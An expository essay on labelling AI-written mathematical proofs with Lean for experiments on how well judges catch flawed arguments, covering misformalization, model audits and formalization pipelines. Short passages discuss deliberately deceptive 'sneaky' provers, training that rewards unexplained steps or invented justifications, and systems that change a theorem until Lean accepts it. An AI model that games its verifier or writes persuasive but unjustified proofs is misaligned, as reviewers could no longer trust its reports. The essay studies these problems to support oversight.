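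At the 2024 IMO, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four of them asked for an answer as well as a proof ("Find all functions…"), so Gemini proposed hundreds of answers and AlphaProof disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then proved three of the five problems, including one that only five human contestants had solved. Each proof took two to three days of training on variants of the problem, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours for all six problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

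### Writing prose from a Lean proof

A researcher can't simply give AlphaProof's proofs to the judges. Most people who can judge a mathematical argument can't read Lean, and those who can might just run the code. Somebody has to turn it into prose first, and the code may contain surprisingly little to work from. This Lean proof shows again that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_sum (x y : Nat) (hx : x % 2 = 0) (hy : y % 2 = 0) :
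    (x + y) % 2 = 0 := by
  omega
```

Here `x % 2` means the remainder after dividing x by 2. The whole proof is `omega`, a tactic that automatically settles many questions about adding and comparing whole numbers. It builds a complete formal argument for the kernel, but people would not want to read that argument. The code contains no k or p, so the writer has to work out the usual argument independently. A careless writer might again use one letter for both numbers, adding a flaw that the Lean proof does not have.

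AlphaProof's training probably makes this harder. It deducts one point per tactic, however much the tactic proves, which favours powerful tactics that leave out the explanation. A writer may also drop a condition that is implicit in the code, or write "similarly" about a case that the Lean proof handles differently. The name of a Mathlib theorem can mislead if the textbook theorem of the same name needs stronger assumptions.

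Lean proofs with intermediate claims are easier to translate into prose. The instruction `have` states such a claim and proves it before the main argument continues. If the writer keeps the same claims in the same order, every claim in the prose will be true, although the reasons given may be wrong.

A mathematician could write the prose explanations, but that would be slow and expensive. An AI model could write them cheaply, and its mistakes would probably be more useful for the experiment. Either way, the experiment measures whether judges notice a bad explanation of a correct proof. This matters because people are likely to encounter many Lean proofs through AI-written explanations. But the experiment doesn't show whether judges would notice a mistake in a prover's own reasoning, because AlphaProof's accepted proofs contain none.

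### Newer Lean provers

Later Lean provers have made it much easier to obtain correct formal proofs. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam. Axiom Math's AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. Harmonic's Aristotle performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO. AlphaProof's 56% on the Putnam came from older problems, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but finding a Lean proof is no longer the main difficulty for problems at this level.

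Access has improved too. Hubert and colleagues say training a system like AlphaProof is probably beyond most academic groups, but Harmonic offers a public API for Aristotle, so a small research team could submit its own theorems.

Axiom's prover also led Lean's public leaderboard for difficult formalization problems, with 264 solved. According to the Lean site, the organizers prefer problems that already have a published informal solution. That solution would be most useful as a reference for whoever checks the labels. It is less suitable as the prose shown to judges, because a person usually wrote it, judges may be able to find it online, and the prover may have proved the theorem in another way.

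Some Lean provers do produce prose as they work. Aristotle combines its search with reasoning in ordinary language. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes Kimina-Prover, which alternates between sentences and pieces of Lean code. Such prose is closer to what judges need, but it consists of working notes for a Lean proof. Lean does not check the notes, and the finished code need not follow the plan in them. A researcher would have to edit them into a proof before using them, and the editing could remove mistakes or add new ones.

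### Systems that write only prose

Unlike AlphaProof, an experimental OpenAI model wrote its proofs for the 2025 IMO problems in prose, without Lean or any other tool. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* reports that the model solved five of the six problems in an internal test under competition conditions and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Three former medallists graded the proofs independently.

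Such proofs are well suited to testing judges. The model wrote the argument itself, so any mistakes are its own, and the problems are short enough for a good student to follow. But three medallists can't grade the millions of attempts a model makes in training. The mathematician Terence Tao had said of this kind of grading a month earlier, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those."

Developers can instead train a language model to grade prose proofs, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did for DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025). DeepSeek used the grades as a reward for the model that writes the proofs, so that model needs neither Lean nor a person to mark every attempt. But the grader is the kind of judge that the experiment is supposed to test, and it can make mistakes. Its grades could help a researcher choose proofs that look convincing. They should not serve as labels, because a judge that made the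 same mistakes as the grader would then be scored as correct.

Even experts struggle to label proofs of research problems as sound or flawed, as Abouzaid's First Proof team found. OpenAI tried an internal model on all ten of the team's problems, and says in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that proofs of them are hard to verify without expert review.

### Prose with a Lean version: OpenAI's manuscripts

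OpenAI's more recent releases contain both prose and Lean. In August 2026 it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Its model generated the mathematical arguments, and its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs. The collection is less useful for testing judges because the staff may have corrected mistakes in the prose, in which case judges would be assessing the joint work of the model and the staff.

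The Navier–Stokes result followed in September. OpenAI said that its model spent about 88 hours finding the solution and 17 hours formalizing and verifying it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The Lean version was written second, but it apparently differs from the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, whose team compared the two, thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but in a different way. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A researcher therefore has to check that each paper and its Lean version agree, whichever was written first.

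OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts are the largest collection so far. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Nearly all of the results came from a single AI agent responding to a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. It would help an experimenter that most of the proofs came from the same system under similar conditions.

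The Lean labels are harder to use than the 42% figure suggests. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index to part of the release, puts a "Lean" badge on a whole family if OpenAI's collection contains a formalization for it. A family may contain several papers, including alternative proofs of the same result, and a Lean proof that follows one of them does not show whether the others are sound. The researcher would have to match each formalization to a particular paper. But if one alternative proof turns out to be sound and another flawed, they form the kind of matched pair the experiment needs.

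The release also contains documented mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of the sign error and revised 14 others, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) and Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) report. Each withdrawn manuscript has a note explaining the gap, and OpenAI keeps earlier versions public. The experiment needs mistakes like these, which an AI system made without anyone asking it to.

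But these examples are too few for a test with 100 flawed proofs, and some of the 14 revisions only clarified an assumption or corrected a citation. The errors may also be unusually easy to find. OpenAI said it found them in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, and a one-day audit will probably catch the more obvious mistakes first.

The problems that the model failed to solve may be a better source of flawed proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to publish those too. His argument is about open science, but the failures would also help research on judges. If the model produced a convincing but flawed proof for even a few hundred of the roughly 4,000 problems, that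 would be far more than the corrections have provided so far. The published manuscripts alone also can't give a realistic base rate of flaws, because they were selected from a larger set of attempts.

Finding competent judges for the manuscripts would be difficult. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of them in his own area. Infobae reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and that just one had a Lean proof. The quality of the writing varies. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI garbage, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. A judge might reject a sound proof because it is unreadable. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases. That should reduce this problem,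 but it would also make the flawed proofs more persuasive.

Putnam problems would be more practical for a first experiment with students. A general model could write a prose proof of each problem without seeing a Lean version, and a second system could then try to formalize it. The prose should come first so that it contains the first model's own reasoning and mistakes. The Lean provers can already handle most problems at this level, and there are enough specialists to check the doubtful cases. The research manuscripts could come later, with mathematicians as judges.

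### Which mistakes remain after training

A prover's training may affect which mistakes judges encounter, but for Lean this is conjecture. AlphaProof writes no prose, and OpenAI has not released the model that wrote the 722 manuscripts, so outsiders can't retrain it and compare the results.

Lean rejects a proof with a wrong sign or a missing case. A model trained on Lean's verdicts may therefore make fewer such errors, even in proofs it writes in prose. The sign error in the October release suggests that this training doesn't reliably prevent them in prose, although it is unclear how much of it OpenAI gave that model.

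The reward, however, depends only on the code. A model that proves a step with `omega` earns full reward without explaining the step in a way a person could follow. When asked for prose, the model may write "clearly" or invent a reason. Training against Lean could therefore leave fewer calculation errors and relatively more gaps in explanation. Judges may find the gaps harder to spot, because every line can be true even when the argument doesn't justify it.

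Lean's conventions might even introduce mistakes into prose proofs. To give every expression a value, Lean defines division by zero as 0 and, for natural numbers, 3 − 5 as 0. A step that works under these conventions can fail in ordinary mathematics. A model with a lot of practice in Lean might divide by x in prose without checking that x isn't zero, because the corresponding step worked in Lean.

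If a prover trains on a learned grader's verdicts instead, the grader penalizes the mistakes it detects, so those it misses are more likely to survive. Something similar seems to have happened with Kirchner and colleagues' "sneaky" prover, but they deliberately rewarded deception. Whether a prover would drift in the same direction if training rewarded only good grades is a separate question.

A researcher could test these guesses by training one copy of a model on Lean's verdicts and another on a learned grader's. Both copies would then write prose proofs of the same theorems, and experts would classify the first mistake in each proof without knowing which copy wrote it. If the copies made different kinds of mistake, a judge's false acceptance rate on one copy's proofs might not hold for the other's. Experiments that mix proofs from several systems should therefore report this rate separately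 for each system.

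## Writing the theorem in Lean and checking that it says what was meant

To formalize a prose proof, someone must first write its theorem in Lean. The kernel can't check that the Lean statement matches the prose, because the prose isn't part of its input, so it will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

Such a misformalization can lead to wrong labels in either direction. If the formal statement is easier than the prose theorem, Lean may accept a proof of it even though the prose theorem is false, and the researcher may then label a flawed proof as sound. If the formal statement is false but the prose theorem is true, every attempt at a formal proof will fail. Somebody may also prove the negation in Lean, which would look like strong evidence against a sound proof.

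### How the meaning slips

Many slips come from Lean's conventions. Lean treats 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so it accepts this theorem:

```lean
theorem other_solution : ∃ x : Nat, x ≠ 5 ∧ x - 5 = 0 := ⟨3, by decide⟩
```

A reader would take the statement to mean that some number other than 5 solves x − 5 = 0, which is false. In Lean, 3 is a solution, and the tactic `decide` confirms this by calculation. If the writer had declared x as an integer, the statement would have its usual meaning and could not be proved.

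Division by zero causes similar trouble. In the next example, which needs Mathlib, ℚ stands for the rational numbers:

```lean
theorem zero_reciprocal : ∃ x : ℚ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

No number has this property in ordinary mathematics, but 0 does in Lean. The convention is harder to notice when the writer doesn't use a division sign. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI translation of a textbook claim that a set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if multiplying or inverting its members never leads outside the set. The textbook assumes that the matrices have inverses, but Mathlib gives every matrix an "inverse", which is the zero matrix if no true inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions but lacks the identity matrix, so the formal statement is false. Three human reviewers scored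 this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

Writers also leave out hypotheses that a human reader would supply:

```lean
theorem has_least (S : Set ℕ) : ∃ m ∈ S, ∀ n ∈ S, m ≤ n := by
  sorry
```

This is meant to express that every set of natural numbers has a smallest member. The empty set has no members, so the statement is false and nobody can replace the `sorry` with a proof. The writer needs to add the hypothesis that S isn't empty.

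The most misleading mistake may be a condition that nothing satisfies:

```lean
theorem square_smaller (x : Nat) (h0 : 0 < x) (h1 : x < 1) : x * x < x := by
  omega
```

The writer wanted to say that a number between 0 and 1 is larger than its square, but declared x as a natural number instead of a real number. No natural number is between 0 and 1. Lean accepts the proof because `omega` finds the contradiction between the two hypotheses, and it would accept the same proof if the conclusion were `x * x = 7`. Mathematicians call a statement with contradictory hypotheses vacuous.

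A condition can also be true in every case and so have no effect. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a theorem about when a complex function has a logarithm. One of its conditions concerns what the function does to every loop in its domain. The AI translation introduced a loop but never used it, which left a condition that was always true. Under the formal statement, a function therefore has a logarithm whenever it is never zero. This is false for g(z) = z on the complex plane without 0.

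### Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis

A famous conjecture shows how much thought a single line can need. The Riemann Hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how the prime numbers are distributed. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are its "trivial" zeros, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* gives Mathlib's version, shown here with a comment on each clause:

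```lean
∀ (s : ℂ),                         -- every complex number s
  riemannZeta s = 0 →              -- at which the zeta function is zero
  (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →   -- other than the trivial zeros
  s ≠ 1 →                          -- and other than the number 1
  s.re = 1 / 2                     -- has real part one half
```

In the opening clause, ℂ stands for the complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1 and a is the real part. If the writer had used the real numbers instead of ℂ, there would be nothing interesting left to prove, because the zeta function's only real zeros are the trivial ones.

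The next clause, `riemannZeta s = 0`, limits the claim to zeros of the function, so its meaning depends on how Mathlib defines `riemannZeta`. When s has a real part above 1, the zeta function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. For other values of s the sum doesn't converge, and mathematicians extend the function another way. A definition that used only the sum would make every number with real part 1 or less a zero, because Lean assigns the value 0 to a sum that doesn't converge. The hypothesis as stated in Lean would then be false. Google DeepMind leaves out a related conjecture on Dedekind zeta functions because Mathlib so far defines those functions only as a sum, and the spurious zeros would make the formal conjecture provably false.

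The clause `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` excludes the trivial zeros. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the clause uses n + 1 to make the list begin at −2. Without this clause, s = −2 would be a counterexample to the hypothesis.

The purpose of `s ≠ 1` is less obvious. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires `riemannZeta 1` to have one, and its value is a by-product of the definition. The project that produced the formal statement, described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), first announced a version without this clause. The mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that if the arbitrary value at 1 were zero, the formal statement would be false for a reason unrelated to the hypothesis itself. After a long calculation, the project's members found that the value is about −0.98, so their original statement was correct, though nobody knew that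 when they announced it.

In the conclusion, `s.re = 1 / 2`, the value of the fraction depends on its type. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so `1 / 2` as a natural number is 0. Here `s.re` is a real number, so Lean treats `1 / 2` as a real number too.

These details mattered in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. According to MathWorld's *Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof has about 17 million lines of code, and when Alpöge tried to write it out in prose, it ran to more than 250,000 pages. That is too long for anyone to read in full, but people with the right training could still read the statement of the theorem. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's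 theorem matched it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Lean and Mathlib communities as certifying "both the statement and the proof".

### How often AI translations are wrong

Lean rejects some bad statements because a statement has to compile, which means that Lean recognizes every name in it and the types fit together. All the examples above compile, though. Zhang and colleagues measured how often AI translations compile without being faithful, that is, without making the same claim as the prose.

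Researchers took 227 statements from university textbooks on algebra, topology and analysis and had eight AI systems translate them into Lean. Two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored each translation that compiled, and the researchers accepted it if both gave at least 9 out of 10. Every system produced translations that compiled but failed this test. The gap between the share that compiled and the share accepted was largest for an agent, built on GPT-5.2, that could search Mathlib, request drafts from a specialized translation model and read Lean's error messages. Of its translations, 87% compiled but only 58% were accepted. Three people reviewed all 67 of the agent's translations that compiled but were not accepted, and a majority judged 54 of them unfaithful, which is more than a quarter of the agent's translations that compiled.

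The researchers also tested GPT-5.2 with different tools:

| Tools available | Compiled | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 20% |
| Search | 48% | 35% |
| Lean's error messages | 89% | 56% |
| Search, error messages and drafts | 87% | 58% |

Error messages helped the most, but they also raised the number of translations that compiled but failed from 9 to 76. A model that keeps changing a statement until Lean accepts it may end up with one that means something different. The same risk exists when a system can edit a theorem while trying to prove it. The researcher should therefore settle the formal statement before anyone starts on the proof, and later use a comparator to confirm that it hasn't changed.

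### Expert review

The obvious check is for somebody who knows both Lean and the subject to compare the formal statement with the original. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) did this with unusual care in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. Over ten months, they wrote Lean statements by hand for the main theorems of 50 recent papers from the *Annals*, one of the leading journals in pure mathematics. They then reviewed each statement for missing hypotheses, mishandled special cases and misreadings of the paper.

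Experts are especially useful where the prose relies on conventions. For example, "solution of a differential equation" has several precise meanings, and authors don't always specify which one they mean. When Browning and colleagues couldn't tell, they asked the authors. In their review, they also found a definition that said "least real number" where the author must have meant "greatest", because no least number existed.

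But when the team later had AI models audit the 50 statements, the models found mistakes that this review had missed in 11 of the formalizations. Specialists had written these statements slowly before the review, so a single reviewer working through hundreds of AI translations will probably miss more.

Reviewers also disagree about what counts as faithful. In one random sample from Zhang and colleagues, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76–91% of the translations. On harder cases, which a model judge had rejected, they agreed on only 70–75%. A later check in Lean confirmed that two of the translations the majority approved in this harder set were wrong. One lacked the hypothesis a ≤ b, without which the statement was false. An experiment on judges should have at least two people review each statement separately, and the researcher should look into every disagreement instead of taking a vote.

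### Translating the statement back into prose

A reviewer who can't read Lean can still help. A translator who hasn't seen the original theorem turns the formal statement into prose, and the reviewer compares that prose with the original. This is a good way to find a missing hypothesis or a changed type. For example, a reader who saw "For every natural number x between 0 and 1" would notice the mistake in `square_smaller`.

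Back-translation works less well when the mistake is inside a definition. The translator would probably write "inverse" for Mathlib's inverse, so the faulty statement about matrices would read just like the textbook sentence about products and inverses. Asking the translator to explain what each definition does in special cases would help. An AI translator may also recognize a well-known theorem from its Lean version and give the textbook wording, which would hide any difference. Back-translation is therefore more convincing for new or obscure results than for famous ones.

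### Proving consequences and equivalent forms

The kernel can check proofs of facts that should follow if the definitions are right, though it can't compare a formal statement with prose. If a proof of an expected fact fails, the definition is worth rechecking.

Mathlib's *Definition of the Riemann zeta function* lists several such facts. `riemannZeta` equals the usual infinite sum when the real part of s is above 1, and it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. A standard theorem of complex analysis implies that these two properties determine the function everywhere except at 1. A mathematician who checks the two short statements can therefore be confident about `riemannZeta` without working through its complicated definition.

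A stronger check is to prove in Lean that the formal statement is equivalent to a very different version of the same claim. MathWorld lists several for the Riemann Hypothesis. In one, which Jeffrey Lagarias published in 2002, Hₙ stands for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n:

```
sum of the divisors of n  ≤  Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) × ln(Hₙ)    for every n ≥ 1
```

This inequality contains no complex numbers and no zeta function, so a mistake in Mathlib's zeta function could hardly affect it. *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, a Japanese news repost on HeadTopics, reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland tested whether Alpöge's proof also led to equivalent forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

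For ordinary theorems, a program can search for a proof that two Lean translations are equivalent. Zhang and colleagues used a method called BEq to compare 40 translations that an expert had confirmed with 183 other accepted translations of the same statements. BEq proved 113 of the 183 pairs equivalent, including 67 in which the Lean code was substantially different. It left the other 70 undecided, because its search was limited and it can't show that two statements differ.

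Any two proved statements imply each other, even if one is about primes and the other is about triangles. A formal equivalence is therefore useful only if the proof in each direction uses the statement it starts from, which BEq checks. An equivalence check also can't detect a misunderstanding that both versions share, so a human needs to review at least one of them.

### Trying to prove the negation

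If a formal statement is false, somebody may be able to prove its negation, usually by finding a counterexample. Trying this is a good way to find missing hypotheses, because the counterexamples are often very simple, such as an empty set, the number 0 or a matrix without an inverse. When Browning and colleagues asked AI models to audit their statements, they told the models to test special cases and try simple proofs and disproofs.

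The researcher has to check a counterexample against the original theorem to find out where the mistake lies. The formalization is wrong if the counterexample violates a condition stated in the prose, and the theorem itself is false as written if the counterexample meets every condition. The AI audits found missing assumptions of this kind in 7 of the 50 *Annals* papers. One theorem about random polynomials of degree n fails when n = 2, and another paper omits the condition that a set must be nonempty. Browning and colleagues consider nearly all of these slips trivial and corrected the Lean versions to match what the authors evidently meant.

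Slips like these could cause an experiment to score judges incorrectly. Suppose a prose theorem fails only for n = 2, and its proof works for larger n. A judge who rejects the proof because of that case is right about the text, but if the researcher has added n ≥ 3 only to the Lean version, the proof may be labeled "sound" and the judge will lose a point. The researcher should make the same correction to the prose that the judges read.

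Searching for a disproof won't reveal a formal statement that is true but too weak. A proof that comes too easily, like the single tactic that settled `square_smaller`, is the warning sign for that problem. The researcher can also ask for an example that satisfies all the hypotheses at once, which would show that the theorem isn't vacuous. No such example exists for `square_smaller`. For open problems and difficult theorems, the search may find neither a proof nor a disproof, and then it reveals very little.

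### Audits by several models

AI models can carry out many of these checks themselves. Browning and colleagues gave each of their 50 files, along with the original paper, to Claude Fable 5, then to GPT-5.6 Sol and then to Claude Fable 5 again. The results, which people reviewed afterwards, were:

| Result of the AI audits | Papers |
|---|---|
| No mathematically significant problem | 32 |
| Missing assumptions in the paper itself | 7 |
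| Mistakes in the formalization | 11 |

The team fixed the mistakes before releasing the dataset, and nobody had reported another misformalization by early October 2026, though some may remain. The paper combines the results of all three audits, so readers can't tell how many mistakes one audit would have found.

Larger collections with less intensive checking need continual repair. Browning and colleagues counted 3,604 formal statements in Formal Conjectures, a repository of mainly unsolved problems, and 511 merged fixes for misformalizations. That is about one fix for every seven statements, although some statements may have needed several. Unsolved problems are particularly hard to check because there is no known proof to try on the formal version.

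Models differ in how well they notice unfaithful statements. Zhang and colleagues used 59 translations by Harmonic's Aristotle as an independent test. The combined verdict of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human majority on 54 of them (92%). People considered 44 of the 46 accepted translations faithful, as well as 3 of the 13 rejected ones. For labelling proofs, wrongly rejecting a translation is better than wrongly accepting one, because a wrong rejection leads to a second look, while a wrong acceptance may produce a wrong label.

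Smaller models do much worse. zhi0467's blog post *Can LLMs tell if a Lean 4 statement is faithful* tested two open models on more than a thousand translations that compiled. When the better one, Qwen3.6-27B, called a translation faithful, it was right 76% of the time, or 84% when it had a correct Lean version to compare against. On a smaller set of mostly graduate-level problems, it accepted 37% of the unfaithful translations. A researcher who already has a carefully checked Lean version of a theorem should give it to the auditor.

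An audit model can also fall behind the models it checks. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and it rejected 54 that compiled. A further review, by Opus 5.5 with access to Lean and then by GPT-6.1 Sol, found only 4 real translation errors among them. It attributed most of the other rejections to misjudgments by GPT-5.2, and the rest at least partly to ambiguous or false textbook statements. This review was also fallible: it missed about one error in six when the researchers tested it against human labels, and Opus 5.5 was reviewing its own translations. But in nine cases GPT-5.2 had given different grades to statements that Lean proved equivalent.

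The researchers explain this with base rates. Imagine a judge that wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 1% are unfaithful, just 8% are correct. As translators improve, people will have to go through more false alarms to find each real mistake.

Some training methods already depend on such translations without a person checking each one. In *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a model answers a mathematics problem many times, and its most common answer earns a reward only if the system can verify it in Lean. The researchers state that this requires a faithful formalization, and argue that imperfect translation mainly prevents answers from being certified. But a translation that is easier than the original problem could also let a wrong answer through.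 One mistaken reward may make little difference in a long training run, but in an experiment with 100 flawed proofs, each wrong label changes the measured false acceptance rate by about a percentage point.

### Theorems that are hard to state

Some theorems never reach these checks, because Mathlib lacks the definitions needed to state them. Browning and colleagues rated all 207 papers that the *Annals* published between 2020 and mid-2026 on how hard it would be to state their main results in Lean. Level 1 meant that Mathlib already had everything needed, and level 5 meant that writing the definitions alone would be a major research project. They completed 50 statements, including 36 for level 1 papers and none for the 74 papers at levels 4 and 5.

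A few of the 50 theorems have elementary statements but are very hard to prove, because they depend on a classification of finite groups whose proof runs to more than ten thousand pages. Even so, provers have made rapid progress. Lean FRO's public leaderboard, LeanEval, added the dataset on 17 August 2026, and by 2 October it had accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 theorems. Axiom Math's prover had submitted proofs of all 40, ahead of two other entries with 34 and 33. Entrants chose how much computing and human help to use, so the ranking is not a controlled comparison. The proofs also show that those 40 formal statements are true, although any of them could still be weaker than intended.

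The dataset also covers subjects unevenly. It includes 8 of the 13 papers in combinatorics and 20 of the 50 in number theory, but only 2 of the 29 on partial differential equations and none of the 16 on Lie groups and related topics. AlphaProof, by contrast, solved relatively few Olympiad problems in combinatorics. A researcher who draws theorems only from what Lean can currently express and prove will therefore get an unrepresentative sample of mathematics.

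## Formalizing the argument, and what the verdict says about the prose

Once a researcher has settled the formal statement, an AI system can try to translate the prose argument into Lean as well. What we can conclude about the prose from the result depends on how closely the translation follows it.

### From prose to a complete Lean proof

Here is a sound proof of the theorem that if 4 and 6 both divide a natural number n, then 12 divides n. Since 4 divides n, n = 4a for some natural number a. Since 6 divides n, so does 3. So 3 divides 4a and, because 3 and 4 have no common factor, 3 divides a. Therefore 12 divides n.

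Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, describe a system that checks students' proofs in Lean and returns feedback in ordinary language. A language model first splits the text into its smallest claims. It also works out what a word such as "hence" refers to, and separates claims that need proof from phrases such as "write n = 4a", which only introduce notation. The system then writes each claim in Lean, with `sorry` where the proof belongs. For the example, the result could look like this:

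```lean
theorem twelve_dvd (n : Nat) (h4 : 4 ∣ n) (h6 : 6 ∣ n) : 12 ∣ n := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := h4             -- write n = 4a
  have step1 : 3 ∣ n := by sorry   -- 6 divides n, so 3 does too
  have step2 : 3 ∣ a := by sorry   -- 3 divides 4a, so it divides a
  have step3 : 12 ∣ n := by sorry  -- therefore 12 divides n
  exact step3
```

The symbol `∣` means "divides". (LeanSide makes each claim a separate lemma, or small theorem, instead of a line in one proof.)

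Next, a prover tries to replace each `sorry` with a proof. If Lean rejects an attempt, the prover receives the error message and tries again, until Lean accepts a proof or the attempts run out. Here the tactic `omega` can fill all three gaps. Finally, the system assembles the proved claims and checks that they establish the theorem, because a proof can contain only true claims and still not reach its conclusion. This happened in 24 of the 137 student proofs in the LeanSide study.

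Harder claims need further splitting. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* by Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describes Pistis, a system for Euclid's geometry that first gives an automatic solver 30 seconds to prove a claim. If the solver fails, a language model proposes smaller claims that would together be enough to prove the original, and Pistis treats each in the same way. The idea of guiding a formal prover with an informal proof goes back at least to *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* by Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2023).

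Error messages usually help the prover, but not always. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (Klingner, Bladek et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 50 competition problems and 50 problems that depend on newly introduced definitions, all already stated in Lean. Each model had either up to 32 independent attempts at a problem or up to 32 rounds of revising its last attempt using Lean's error messages. With revision, the models solved on average 7.7 percentage points more of the competition problems, but 1.4 points fewer of the problems with new definitions, where Claude Opus 4.7 gained 22 points and Gemini 3 Flash lost 24. The researchers suspect that some models lose track of earlier errors because Lean's messages are so long.

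Klingner and colleagues attached each model's proof to the original formal statement, so a model couldn't pass by changing the theorem. When a pipeline translates a prose proof, the claims inside it need the same protection. Pistis blocks changes to those claims while the prover works.

### The Erdős counterexample

These pipelines can now handle research mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

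A square grid with unit spacing has about 2n such pairs. Rescaling the grid gives more. Most points have only 4 neighbours at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 3² + 4² = 5², so shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 roughly triples the number of unit distances. Erdős used larger versions of this trick and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In symbols, the number of pairs would never exceed

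```
n^(1 + C / log log n)
```

for some constant C. As n grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero, so the number of pairs would grow only slightly faster than n itself. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number that doesn't shrink.

OpenAI explains that Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers, and that the new argument replaces them with more complicated number systems. The mathematician Will Sawin, cited by The Decoder, says the key was to keep the scale fixed within each system and move to ever richer systems. The proof that suitable systems exist depends on class field theory, a deep part of number theory from the early 20th century.

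Kevin Buzzard describes the formalization in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), a post on his Xena Project blog. Several mathematicians had already checked the argument when OpenAI announced it, but Buzzard's first question was whether anyone had formalized the counterexample, and nobody had. Within a week, the company Logical Intelligence sent him a Lean version that assumed some of the background theory.

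Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) reports that the company's system reduced about 30 assumed results to two textbook theorems that Mathlib did not yet contain. The finished proof had 33,087 lines. Buzzard found errors in how the first version stated the assumed theorems, and the system corrected them in a second attempt.

On 26 June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete formalization that assumed nothing beyond the axioms. OpenAI's model Sol had written 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks. For comparison, Buzzard puts Mathlib at 2.3 million lines, written over nine years.

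Asher (2026) points out in *Formalize everything, now!* that the new argument is short and that the complete version is much longer because it has to build up class field theory. A researcher testing judges may not need to include that theory. If a prose proof cites a well-known theorem, the Lean version can assume it, and the label then applies to the new reasoning, which is what a judge reads. In the Erdős case, the version with two assumptions was about 36 times shorter. But someone has to check the assumed theorems as carefully as the main statement, and check that the prose cites them correctly.

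Anthropic reports a later, larger project in which dozens of Claude agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days in August 2026, using about 13 million lines. The agents followed a published, simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof. They worked on Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026) describes as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs, a structure that lets many agents work in parallel. Asher compared the code with its sources and found that its statements often specialize or repackage the literature instead of translating it. The project therefore confirms the theorem but doesn't check the published proof line by line.

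### What each verdict means

If the formal statement matches the prose theorem and the Lean proof depends only on the standard axioms, there are three possible results:

| Result | What it shows about the theorem | What it shows about the prose proof |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts a complete proof | The theorem is true | The prose may still be flawed, because the formalizer can repair a gap or take another route |
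| Lean rejects the attempt, or the formalizer gives up | Nothing | The prose may still be sound |
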